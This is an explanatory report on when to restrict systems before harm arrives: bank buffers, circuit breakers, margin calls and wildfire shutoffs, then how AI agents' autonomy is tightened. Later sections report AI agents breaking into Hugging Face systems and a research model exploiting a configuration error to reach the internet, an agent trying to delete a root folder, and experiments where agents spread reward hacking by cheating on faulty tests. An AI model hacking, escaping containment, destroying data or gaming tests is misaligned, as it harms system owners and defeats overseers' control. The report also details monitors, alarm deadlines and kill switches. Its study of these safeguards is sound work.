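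Few regulators had raised the buffer much before the pandemic. *The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020) covers 33 advanced economies, mostly in Europe. By the end of 2019, 15 of them had announced a buffer above zero, including eight that had announced 2 percent or more. Worldwide use was lower. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, three quarters of the Basel Committee's 28 member jurisdictions had never raised the buffer above zero.

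Regulators therefore had little to release when Covid-19 arrived. *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, puts the average EU countercyclical buffer at 0.3 percent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2019. Euro area regulators eased capital requirements by €140 billion at the start of the pandemic, but only €12 billion of this came from the countercyclical buffer.

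The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that the regulators who cut their buffers in 2020 had raised them to guard against a different danger. The buffers were useful where they existed, but partly by luck. Better forecasts of credit booms would not necessarily have helped, because a credit boom did not cause the pandemic.

A notice period can prevent a restriction from taking effect, as happened with Britain's first attempt. The Bank of England gave banks 12 months' notice of a 0.5 percent buffer. In 2016, after the vote to leave the European Union, it cancelled the buffer before the notice period ended.

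### A buffer for normal times

Many regulators now keep the buffer above zero even when they see no unusual risk. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that have adopted or are adopting this approach, with normal rates between 0.5 and 2 percent. The ECB and ESRB also count 17, but all of theirs are in the European Economic Area and some have no fixed target.

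Regulators made this change partly because timing is too hard. One reason they give is that they may identify a risk late or underestimate it. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer likewise describe starting early as the more robust strategy, because of delays and the difficulty of measuring financial imbalances. The change also deals with shocks that no credit indicator could predict. According to the Basel Committee, the Bank of England released its buffer after the referendum and during Covid-19, two events for which it could not have built up the buffer in advance.

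But regulators still rely on forecasting, because they plan to raise the buffer further in a boom, and the normal rate may be too low for a severe crisis. The Bank of England estimates that in 2007, British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. With a normal rate of 2 percent, regulators would have had to add another 1.5 to 3 percentage points in time. In most of the European countries that the ECB and ESRB surveyed, regulators start building the buffer sooner under the new approach, which also spreads the cost over more years, but the buffer is not expected to be any larger at the peak of a boom.

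When a regulator raises the buffer only in dangerous times, people can take the increase as a sign that a crisis is coming. The Reserve Bank of Australia argues that a standing buffer, which is positive in normal times, avoids sending this signal. Some regulators had to change the law before they could adopt one. Until 2023, for example, Hong Kong law allowed a positive buffer only when credit growth was excessive.

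The cost depends on what else regulators change. When the Bank of England decided in 2019 to raise its normal buffer rate from 1 to 2 percent, regulators lowered other requirements to keep banks' total capacity to absorb losses about the same, which replaced a fixed requirement with one they could release. In June 2026, the Bank kept the rate at 2 percent to prepare for "unexpected future shocks", even though it warned about AI share prices in its July report. It also cautions that banks may need several years to rebuild buffers after a release.

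The lender's closest equivalent to a capital buffer is a reserve of trained credit officers. The lender would pay for them in normal times and put them to work in a downturn. This reserve would help whatever caused the downturn, whereas officers hired in response to a credit warning might arrive too late or never be needed.

### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

Stock exchanges avoid the problem of forecasting by using circuit breakers, which halt trading only after prices have fallen by a set amount. Some proposals for AI trading would use similar market-wide stops.

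US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. Under the current rule, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

The exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, each time at 7 percent.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the day before |
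|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index had already lost about 12 percent from its February peak before the first of these days. It never fell 13 percent in one day, but it closed down more than 7 percent on three of the four days and kept falling until 23 March, when the US Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary. The halts gave traders time to check prices and find cash, but they didn't end the fall.

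China's trading halts went much worse. A rule that took effect on 4 January 2016 halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7 percent. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January, it reached the first limit 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

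One explanation is the magnet effect, in which an approaching limit speeds up selling. Someone who must sell today will hurry if the market is about to close, and the extra selling pushes the price towards the limit. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derive this effect from a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the limit.

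Actual markets are harder to interpret, because a price that has fallen by 4 percent is more likely than usual to fall by 5 percent even without a limit. China's rule was especially likely to cause a rush to sell, because its two limits were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States, and the second closed the market for the day. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, because the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The Shanghai Composite index lost about 12 percent by 7 January and almost 23 percent by the end of the month, so roughly half of the fall came after the regulator dropped the rule.

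The US halts provide little support for a strong magnet effect. Three came within five minutes of the opening, after futures prices had plunged overnight, so traders had hardly any time to rush to sell before prices hit the limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, although the exchanges were judging their own rule. The magnet effect remains plausible, and is most likely where limits are close together and halts are long, but these episodes don't show how large it is.

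A lender could cause a similar rush by announcing that officers will review large credit increases starting next month. Customers who expect a refusal would apply at once, while the agent could still approve them. The lender can avoid this by announcing the restriction only when it takes effect.

### Margin calls in a crisis

Futures traders deposit margin, which is cash or safe securities, with a clearing house that covers losses if a trader defaults. Clearing houses usually base the initial deposit on recent volatility, so they demand more after large price swings. Traders must also pay for their losses in cash, often on the same day.

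The GARCH example from the section on financial markets shows how these demands add up. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of stock futures and must deposit three times the forecast standard deviation of daily returns. When the forecast is 1 percent, it deposits $3 million. After the market falls by 5 percent, the forecast rises to 1.71 percent and the required deposit rises to about $5.1 million. The fund must add about $2.1 million to its deposit, on top of the $5 million it has lost.

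If many funds sell assets to raise cash for margin deposits, prices fall further, volatility rises and clearing houses ask for larger deposits. International regulators estimated that initial margin at clearing houses rose by about $300 billion in March 2020. The deposits protected the clearing houses, but they also took cash from traders when it was hardest to raise. Investors sold even US government bonds, which they normally buy in a crisis.

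European rules require clearing houses to dampen these swings. One option they allow is to collect 25 percent more margin in calm times than the model requires, and let the extra run down when volatility rises. In the example, the fund would deposit $3.75 million beforehand and only about $1.4 million more after the fall. As with the bank buffer, part of the restriction is in place beforehand instead of being triggered automatically.

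The lender would face a similar problem if it tied human review to volatility. Suppose it sends 200 changes a day to officers when the forecast standard deviation is 1 percent, and raises that number in proportion to the forecast. After the fall, it would need seven officers instead of four or five to check about 340 changes a day. It would need the extra officers the next day, when other lenders might also be looking for them.

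### Switching off power before a fire

Power lines can start wildfires when strong winds bring them down or blow branches into them, so utilities in California switch off lines before dangerous weather. They have much better forecasts than lenders do, because meteorologists understand what causes dry, strong winds and can check their predictions many times a year. State guidelines ask utilities to alert emergency services two to three days ahead and other customers one to two days ahead, where possible.

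Precautionary power shutoffs are expensive and can endanger people who rely on electrical medical equipment. From 9 October 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses, some for several days. Michael Wara of Stanford University estimated that this could cost the economy about $2.5 billion. The state regulator later penalised PG&E $106 million for its handling of that autumn's shutoffs, including its failure to notify many customers.

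A fire can cost far more. In November 2018, a PG&E line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and caused about $16.5 billion in losses, according to the insurer Munich Re. Under the cost-loss rule from the previous section, a $2.5 billion shutoff is worthwhile if it has more than a 15 percent chance of preventing a fire that costly. Including a value for the lives saved lowers the required chance.

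It is hard to know how many shutoffs are false alarms, because even when the wind forecast is right, nobody can observe whether a line would have started a fire had the power stayed on. But crews inspect the lines before restoring power. After the 9 October shutoff, they found wind damage or other hazards in more than 100 places, any of which might have produced sparks. This is some evidence that the danger was real, though it doesn't show how many fires the shutoff prevented.

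Even with a good forecast, a restriction can fail if it doesn't cover the part of the system that causes the harm. PG&E warned customers of a possible shutoff before the Camp Fire, then decided that conditions did not justify one. The shutoff would not have prevented the fire, because the programme did not yet cover high-voltage lines like the one that started it. In October 2019, PG&E cut power to local lines in part of Sonoma County but left a high-voltage line on. State investigators found that this line started the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings. A lender could make the same mistake by restricting its AI agent's decisions on credit limits but leaving it free to postpone repayments.

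PG&E has since added a reactive restriction. On many lines in fire-prone areas, equipment now cuts the power within a tenth of a second of detecting a fault, such as a branch touching a wire. This doesn't require a wind forecast, but it causes outages without notice.

### Which conditions made early action work?

The cases differ most in how quickly people could impose the restriction and in how much they controlled.

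| Case | Warning before the restriction | Time to lift it | Cost of a false alarm | Control over the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Lake | More than two weeks before the bloom | About a day | Almost none in the experiment | Complete |
| Bank buffer | Possibly years, but with uncertain timing | Immediate, then years to rebuild | Extra capital, which may make loans dearer | Slight |
| Circuit breaker | None, because it follows a fall | 15 minutes or until the next day | A short interruption, and possibly a rush to sell | None |
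| Volatility-linked margin | Usually none before the first large move | Weeks or months, as volatility fades | Cash that traders can't use elsewhere | None, and it may worsen the fall |
| Power shutoff | Two to three days | Hours to days, after inspections | Up to billions of dollars for a large shutoff | Over the lines but not the wind |

Anticipatory restrictions worked best in Peter Lake and in California, where warnings came days or weeks ahead and people could act in that time. A longer warning was less useful to bank regulators, because they could not tell from it when to start the 12-month notice period. Mistaken restrictions also did less harm when they could be reversed quickly. An unnecessary 15-minute halt does little damage, but a utility that has switched off thousands of kilometres of power line must inspect the line before restoring power.

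Like a lender facing a recession, the utility can only limit its own exposure. But it can check its forecasts against the actual winds every autumn, while a lender in any one country may have only one or two past financial crises to test its alarm on.

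## On what signals is AI autonomy tightened today?

Most published designs and company rules restrict an AI agent in response to something that has already happened, such as unusual data, a run of errors or a security breach. A company can restrict an agent by degrees, whereas a utility that fears a fire has to switch off a whole line.

### Five ways to restrict an agent

| Restriction | Example for the lender | Main weakness |
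|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | An officer signs off every new limit | It takes staff, and hurried officers may approve without reading |
| Narrower permissions | The agent may lower limits but not raise them | The agent can still do harm with the permissions it keeps |
| Spending and rate limits | The agent may offer at most $500,000 of new credit a day | Harm continues, but more slowly |
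| Reversible actions only | The agent may make only offers that the lender can withdraw | The lender can't take back money that a customer has spent |
| Full stop | The agent sets no limits | Every customer waits, including those who pose no risk |

Only approval steps reduce autonomy in the strict sense, but companies combine them with the others.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. Seven constrained autonomy directly by having users confirm, approve or revise the agent's planned actions. One agent, for example, needs confirmation before it runs a function that deletes a policy. Eight developers limited the agent's tools, and nine controlled which data and tools it could access. Three set time or budget limits, and some made sure people could undo the agent's actions. Fifteen developers used the most common constraint,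 replacing some of the agent's free choices with fixed steps or responses.

Approval steps may be more common than seven out of 35 suggests, because each developer listed the controls for only one risk. Most of these controls are standing restrictions. Twelve developers said that precautions made their agents perform less well, and 22 mentioned extra engineering work.

There is little evidence on how well restrictions work for the agents that most need them. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change a network's settings themselves. They propose a contract that ties each level of autonomy to permitted tools, independent checks, spending budgets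 and a requirement to reverse failed changes.

### Triggers before and after the harm

A rule can tighten an AI agent's autonomy before any harm occurs and still be reacting to a shift that has already begun. Suppose a recession begins in March, an agent handling loan applications receives its first unusual ones in April, and the first defaults follow in July. A rule that sends unusual applications to a loan officer would act three months before the defaults, but it would still be reactive because the recession would already be under way.

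Unfamiliar inputs are one early trigger for tightening autonomy. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) describes software that asks a person for help when it finds few similar actions in its memory or when its own risk ratings conflict.

A scheduled change is easier to prepare for because its date is set in advance. For example, the lender's supplier might replace the language model inside the agent, and the new version might treat the same application differently. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes software that regularly checks the supplier's version number and can suspend an agent when that number changes. A lender that knew the date of the change could restrict its agent the day before, without relying on a statistical signal.

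Outside alerts come from other people or systems. Narayanan and Nagaraj include one kind, in which an agent that fails its checks stops, along with every agent that relies on its output. A lender could also act on a central bank's warning, but such warnings rarely give a date.

Later triggers include errors, overrides and incidents. An error trigger counts bad results, such as missed payments. An override trigger counts how often people reject or reverse the agent's decisions. If loan officers normally refuse 5 percent of its proposals but refuse 15 percent this week, something has probably changed, and the lender can see this long before the first default. But at level 5, where the agent has the most autonomy, officers don't review proposals, so the lender loses this signal. An incident, such as a security breach, is usually the clearest trigger but also the latest.

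### How quickly a detector notices a change

Drift detection is the standard reactive method. The detector compares new data with data from a reference period and sounds an alarm when the difference becomes too large to put down to chance. Many detectors use quickest detection, the method behind the alarms at Peter Lake. For a good detector, the average delay between the change and the alarm is roughly:

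**delay ≈ ln(γ)/D**

Here γ is the average number of steps between false alarms, and ln(γ) is its natural logarithm. D measures how different the new data are from the old. If a normally distributed variable shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2.

A detector called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", shows where the formula comes from. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, it takes each reading x, measured in standard deviations above the old average, and adds x − ½ to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative. Before the change, x averages 0, so the total tends to fall and stays near zero. Afterwards, x averages 1, so the total climbs by about ½ per step. To keep false alarms at least 1,000 steps apart on average, the analyst can set the alarm at ln(1,000), or about 6.9, which the total takes about 14 steps to reach.

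The table uses the simple formula, which gives a cautious alarm level. An exact calculation allows a lower level, which cuts the delay to about 10 steps.

| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Delay with one false alarm per 1,000 steps | Delay with one per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 4 steps | 5 steps |
| 1 | 14 steps | 18 steps |
| 0.5 | 55 steps | 74 steps |
| 0.25 | 221 steps | 295 steps |

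Drift detectors work well for large changes but are slow to detect small ones. Halving the size of a change quadruples the detection delay, while making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens it by only a third.

The length of a step matters just as much. The lender's agent changes 5,000 limits a day. If each customer's income counts as one reading and the lender accepts one false alarm a year, the detector would flag a fall of one standard deviation after about 29 customers, or eight minutes if the agent works around the clock. A fall of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 14 hours to flag. But with a monthly index of economic stress, 14 steps take more than a year.

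Real detectors are slower than this or give more false alarms, because the formula assumes that the analyst knows what the data will look like after the change and that the readings are independent. The second assumption fails when, for example, several customers lose their jobs at the same factory.

A bigger difficulty for the lender is that the data it receives soonest may not show the change. Every application lists the customer's income and debts, but the lender learns only months later who has stopped paying. If customers with the same incomes and debts become more likely to default, a detector that monitors only applications will not register the change.

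### When fast detection makes a forecast unnecessary

Suppose a shop's AI agent can grant refunds of up to $20. Staff learn within minutes whether a refund was wrong, and they can switch the agent to human approval at once. If a detector needs 14 refunds to notice a change, the shop loses at most $280 in that time. A forecast could save no more than that, and a single false alarm might cost more in staff time.

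Fourteen steps is far too long to wait if one action can do severe damage. One developer told Lee and colleagues that a cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a computer. A standing approval rule suits such actions better than a detector or a forecast, because a single mistake is enough to cause the damage.

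The lender is somewhere in between. In the cost-loss example, a downturn cost it $1.6 million if it restricted the AI after the downturn began and $600,000 if it did so in advance, so a forecast could save up to $1 million. If faster detection reduced the $1.6 million to $650,000, a forecast could save only $50,000. The $30,000 restriction would then be worth imposing in advance only if the monthly risk of a downturn were above 60 percent.

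But faster detection alone would probably not achieve this. Even if the lender noticed the change in 14 hours, it would still need just over two days to restrict the agent, and the agent's old offers would stay open for weeks. A standing limit on new credit would help by capping what the agent can offer before the restriction takes effect. With a limit of $500,000 a day, the agent could offer at most about $1.4 million in those nearly three days.

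### Three designs and how their developers tested them

AURA scores the risk of every action from 0 to 100. A language model rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility, and the score is a weighted average of these ratings, multiplied by 100. In the sample settings, the agent goes ahead if the score is below 30, takes a precaution if it is between 30 and 60, and passes the decision to a person if it is above 60. In Satta Chiris and Mishra's example, filling in a sign-up form on an untrusted website scores 58, so the agent pauses to confirm the email address and verify the user's identity.

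An average can hide one serious danger. An action rated 0.9 on one dimension and 0.1 on nine others of equal weight scores only 18, so the agent would go ahead. AURA therefore also measures how unevenly the risk is spread and recommends reviewing the outliers when the overall score is low.

AURA can loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. If a user keeps approving sign-ups, the agent can complete later low-risk ones without asking. A lender using AURA would therefore have the fewest checks in place after several calm years, as it would with a credit cap tied to volatility. Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate AURA with the sign-up example but report no measurements of how well it works.

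Narayanan and Nagaraj published their design in July 2026 and tested it in a simulation. They rate each agent's autonomy from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. How strictly a bank must test an agent depends on this rating, the agent's tools and the harm an error could do. The software then monitors the agent's written reasoning for drift. For the riskiest agents, it compares new reasoning with a baseline built from at least 500 samples.

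The simulation contained 17 agents. When one failed, the software stopped the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. The drift detector flagged every agent whose reasoning had changed and none of the others. Narayanan and Nagaraj also tried a common way of setting the alarm level, but it wrongly flagged about 90 percent of the unchanged agents in the riskiest group, so a bank that used it would soon learn to ignore the alarm. These results show that the software works as intended on artificial drift, but they don't show how often it would catch a real change or raise a false alarm in a working bank.

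The third design, from September 2026, relies mainly on how people react to the agent. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) calculate a "regret" index between 0 and 1. The index rises as the agent sends more prompts, as the user answers more slowly, refuses more often or gives up, and as the software's estimate of the user's trust falls. Below 0.6, the agent normally carries on unchanged. From 0.6 it must choose a more cautious action, and at a higher critical level a person takes over.

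In one example, an agent reminds an elderly resident to take medication, and the resident needs 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected five. The index is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five, both low enough for the agent to continue. By the same formula, a sixth prompt would raise the index to about 0.65 if nothing else changed, which is high enough that the agent would have to try something safer.

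In 100 simulations run by Almohammadi and colleagues, their design reduced unnoticed failures almost to zero, compared with 96 percent for a method that used only sensors. The tests favoured their design because they included a frozen sensor, which disables a method that relies on sensors alone.

Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the gate to recordings of seven language models handling 208 tasks from AgentHarm, a set of tests with hidden harmful requests. It helped only the two models that already refused more than 80 percent of these tasks, raising the refusal rate of one from 84.1 percent to 90.9 percent. They conclude that the gate amplifies a model's safety training but can't replace it.

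All three designs could miss the downturn that worries the lender. AURA would classify an ordinary credit-limit increase as familiar. The agent would reason as it did in the calm years, so Narayanan and Nagaraj's detector would find no drift. Customers would gladly accept the higher limits, so the regret index would stay low. The designs monitor the agent and its users, but the downturn would change customers' ability to repay.

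### Does adjustable autonomy improve teamwork?

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) tested whether people work better with an agent whose autonomy changes with the situation. Fifty people each played three eight-minute rounds of a computer game, sorting office deliveries with an AI partner. Ten people had a partner with adaptive autonomy, and the other 40 were split evenly among four fixed levels of autonomy. The adaptive partner acted alone when it was confident about the next step and asked when it was not.

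| Partner's autonomy | Average team score |
|---|---|
| None | 206 |
| Low | 197 |
| Moderate | 203 |
| High | 211 |
| Adaptive | 220 |

Teams with the adaptive partner had the highest average score, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The gap between adaptive and high autonomy was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take roughly 250 rounds at each level, and this experiment had 30. Teams with adaptive or high autonomy did accept significantly more deliveries than the others.

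The experiment gives weak support for adjusting autonomy from moment to moment. It doesn't test tightening autonomy before a regime shift, because the game's rules stayed the same and the agent responded only to the current situation.

### What OpenAI changed after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused its most advanced models in research settings where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume, with stronger barriers between the models and the internet.

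OpenAI's second reason to act came before any known harm. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in the company's safety rules. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that this was possible and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both this evidence and the incident, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have done without the incident.

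The new monitoring rules also set deadlines. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI later automated part of the response. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that if a research model reaches the internet, the system now alerts staff and pauses the work. Once someone orders a halt, a separate system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds. If that separate system fails, output from the most advanced research models also stops.

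Soon afterwards, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause was reactive, but it followed a small breach.

### What Anthropic did without an incident

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

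Anthropic also announced an experimental standing restriction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable.

The training delay is closer to an anticipatory restriction because Anthropic acted before any harm occurred, but it postpones a new model rather than limiting what existing agents may do. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic was therefore responding to a gap in its own safeguards, not to a forecast of when something would go wrong. Companies can often measure such a gap more easily than they can predict a regime shift.

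The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In Lifland's median estimates, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

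These figures come from a model with wide margins of error, and they measure only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days.

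## Do AI agents shorten the time left to act?

Bank runs and market panics used to unfold over days or weeks. If AI agents decide when to sell assets and withdraw money, the same events could take minutes or hours, leaving people little time to restrict the agents once trouble starts. Danielsson and Uthemann argue this in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025) using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

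### Stay or run

When bond prices fall suddenly, a bank or fund can stay, which means keeping its assets and continuing to lend, or run, which means selling assets and calling in loans. If no crisis follows, staying was right, because those that ran sold at low prices unnecessarily. If a crisis does follow, the first to sell get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. Each institution therefore tries to work out what most others will do and do it first. Every sale also lowers prices, which gives the rest a stronger reason to run.

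Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI makes such a run faster and more severe. AI systems detect trouble more precisely than people do, and because many of them use the same data, they tend to reach the same conclusion and can act on it within seconds. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann add that one firm's system can treat another firm's sales as further evidence of trouble, so the firms can all start selling without agreeing to do so.

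The argument assumes that AI always chooses what best serves its objective. It also assumes that the financial system is already fragile because of heavy borrowing, shortages of cash and hidden risks. AI amplifies these weaknesses but does not create them.

A simplified version of such a game shows why speed matters. Let θ measure how healthy the financial system is after the shock. An institution that stays earns b times θ, but loses c times the share of other institutions that get out before prices collapse. An institution that runs earns nothing. A share μ of institutions use AI and always get out in time if they try, while each of the others succeeds with probability p. Staying is the better choice, even if everyone else tries to run, only when:

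**θ > (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]**

If b and c are equal and p is 0.2, the limit is 0.2 without AI, 0.6 if half of the institutions use AI, and 1 if all of them do. After a shock that leaves θ at 0.5, an institution can safely stay in the system without AI, but in the half-automated system it should run if it expects everyone else to.

### How fast would a central bank have to be?

A central bank can stop a run by lending to institutions that need cash, but if a committee has to meet first, the fastest institutions may already have sold. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want central banks to set up facilities that release money automatically. Danielsson (2025) explains in *AI and financial stability* that a published rule could prevent some runs altogether. For example, if firms know that the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by 10 percent, they have no reason to prepare strategies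 that pay off only after a larger fall. But a badly designed rule would encourage firms to exploit it, or to take more risk because they expect a rescue.

Danielsson and Uthemann say that the chance of a crisis depends directly on how well the authorities use AI themselves, but their model has no variable for the authorities' speed, so it can't show how quickly a facility would have to respond.

Their argument is about the time between a shock and the worst of the damage. Debts would still take years to build up, so AI need not shorten the warning from a credit boom. AI also wouldn't make a lender's customers lose their jobs in minutes. It mainly makes reactive restrictions less useful. In the cost-loss example, acting in advance instead of reacting saved the lender $1 million in a downturn. If a faster crisis raised this saving to $1.3 million, the $30,000 restriction would be worth imposing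 in advance once the monthly risk reached 2.3 percent, instead of 3 percent.

### When fast agents steady a market

Fast reactions can also stop a fall. Danielsson says that if a shock is not too serious, the best response is often to buy while others sell, and AI systems that do this stabilise the market. According to the Systemic Risk Centre article, AI would smooth out small fluctuations but make extreme ones more likely. An alarm based on rising volatility might then give less warning than usual before a crash.

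*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities in a simulated market, where a share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as AI agents replaced more of the random traders. Every agent then saw eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market made up almost entirely of AI agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of random traders.

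The test was harsh because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value. But a regime shift could similarly mislead many agents at once, since the data they share would be out of date.

Evidence on whether agents copy each other is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes experiments at the US Federal Reserve in which AI agents followed the crowd less than people did. In another study it covers, AI models copied the analysts' ratings they were shown. None of the studies in the survey measured whether agents copy each other in live markets.

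The speed of AI agents may matter more than whether they share a model. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) compared simulated AI advisers that manage clients' savings and check their risk every day with automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days. The worst five-day market falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the daily advisers. Spreading clients across more AI suppliers made almost no difference. Combining different risk rules, trades spread over several days and limits on market participation made the worst falls 63 percent smaller.

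These figures depend on the rules Kohli gave the advisers, some of which halved a client's risky investments after a 15 percent loss. Still, the result suggests regulators could slow agents down or vary their rules without asking a person to approve each trade.

### What regulators know so far

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on 30 June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (*Agents of change*, 2026). In April, she wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risk could rise quickly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

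She is concerned that agents will respond to the same trigger in similar ways and amplify market swings. She also says it is "unlikely to be realistic" for firms to count on a person to oversee everything their agents do. The Bank is therefore exploring whether markets need safeguards that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a collapse. These would resemble existing circuit breakers, which can themselves cause a rush to sell.

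The Bank is studying such reactions with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched on 4 June, will compare AI agents that manage investments with managers that follow fixed rules. Its poster lists five aims, including finding out what makes agents act alike, whether stress amplifies this, and which interventions help. The partners have not yet published results, so regulators can't yet use the project to estimate how much time they would have.

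### How one cheat spreads

Groups of agents can also change their behaviour without an outside shock. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems, but each problem came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could report the fault or submit code that failed the test. Their instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to pass it.

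Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that always cheated. Every agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds.

That comparison alone does not prove that agents copied their neighbours, but other experiments changed only what agents saw. When a shared record showed one teammate's cheat marked as accepted, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9 to 86 percent. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

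The change was abrupt, but it is less clear whether it would last. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, respectively. Replacing the agents and clearing their conversations might therefore undo most of the change.

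Tests on small groups may not reveal such changes. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports experiments in which pairs of agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Some groups settled on a word that their members had been less likely to choose on their own. Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups, but the group size at which they became almost certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.

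### Could the first cheat serve as a warning?

In Vaid's team experiments, an accepted cheat was a strong sign that more cheating would follow. Of the agents that saw one, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. But the automatic check couldn't recognise the cheat it had accepted, so an operator would need a second check to raise the alarm. This seems feasible, because an AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats.

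The operator would then have to act within one round, before teammates read the record. Rejecting the cheat would not be enough, because 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing it in the record, where it was almost always marked as rejected. A chat message naming the faulty test and the rule worked better when it came early. Among agents given this warning, 20 percent cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the record marked it as accepted.

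The alarm could also be false. On the second problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though the planted agent cheated in every round. An operator who restricted the whole network after the first cheat would have done so unnecessarily.

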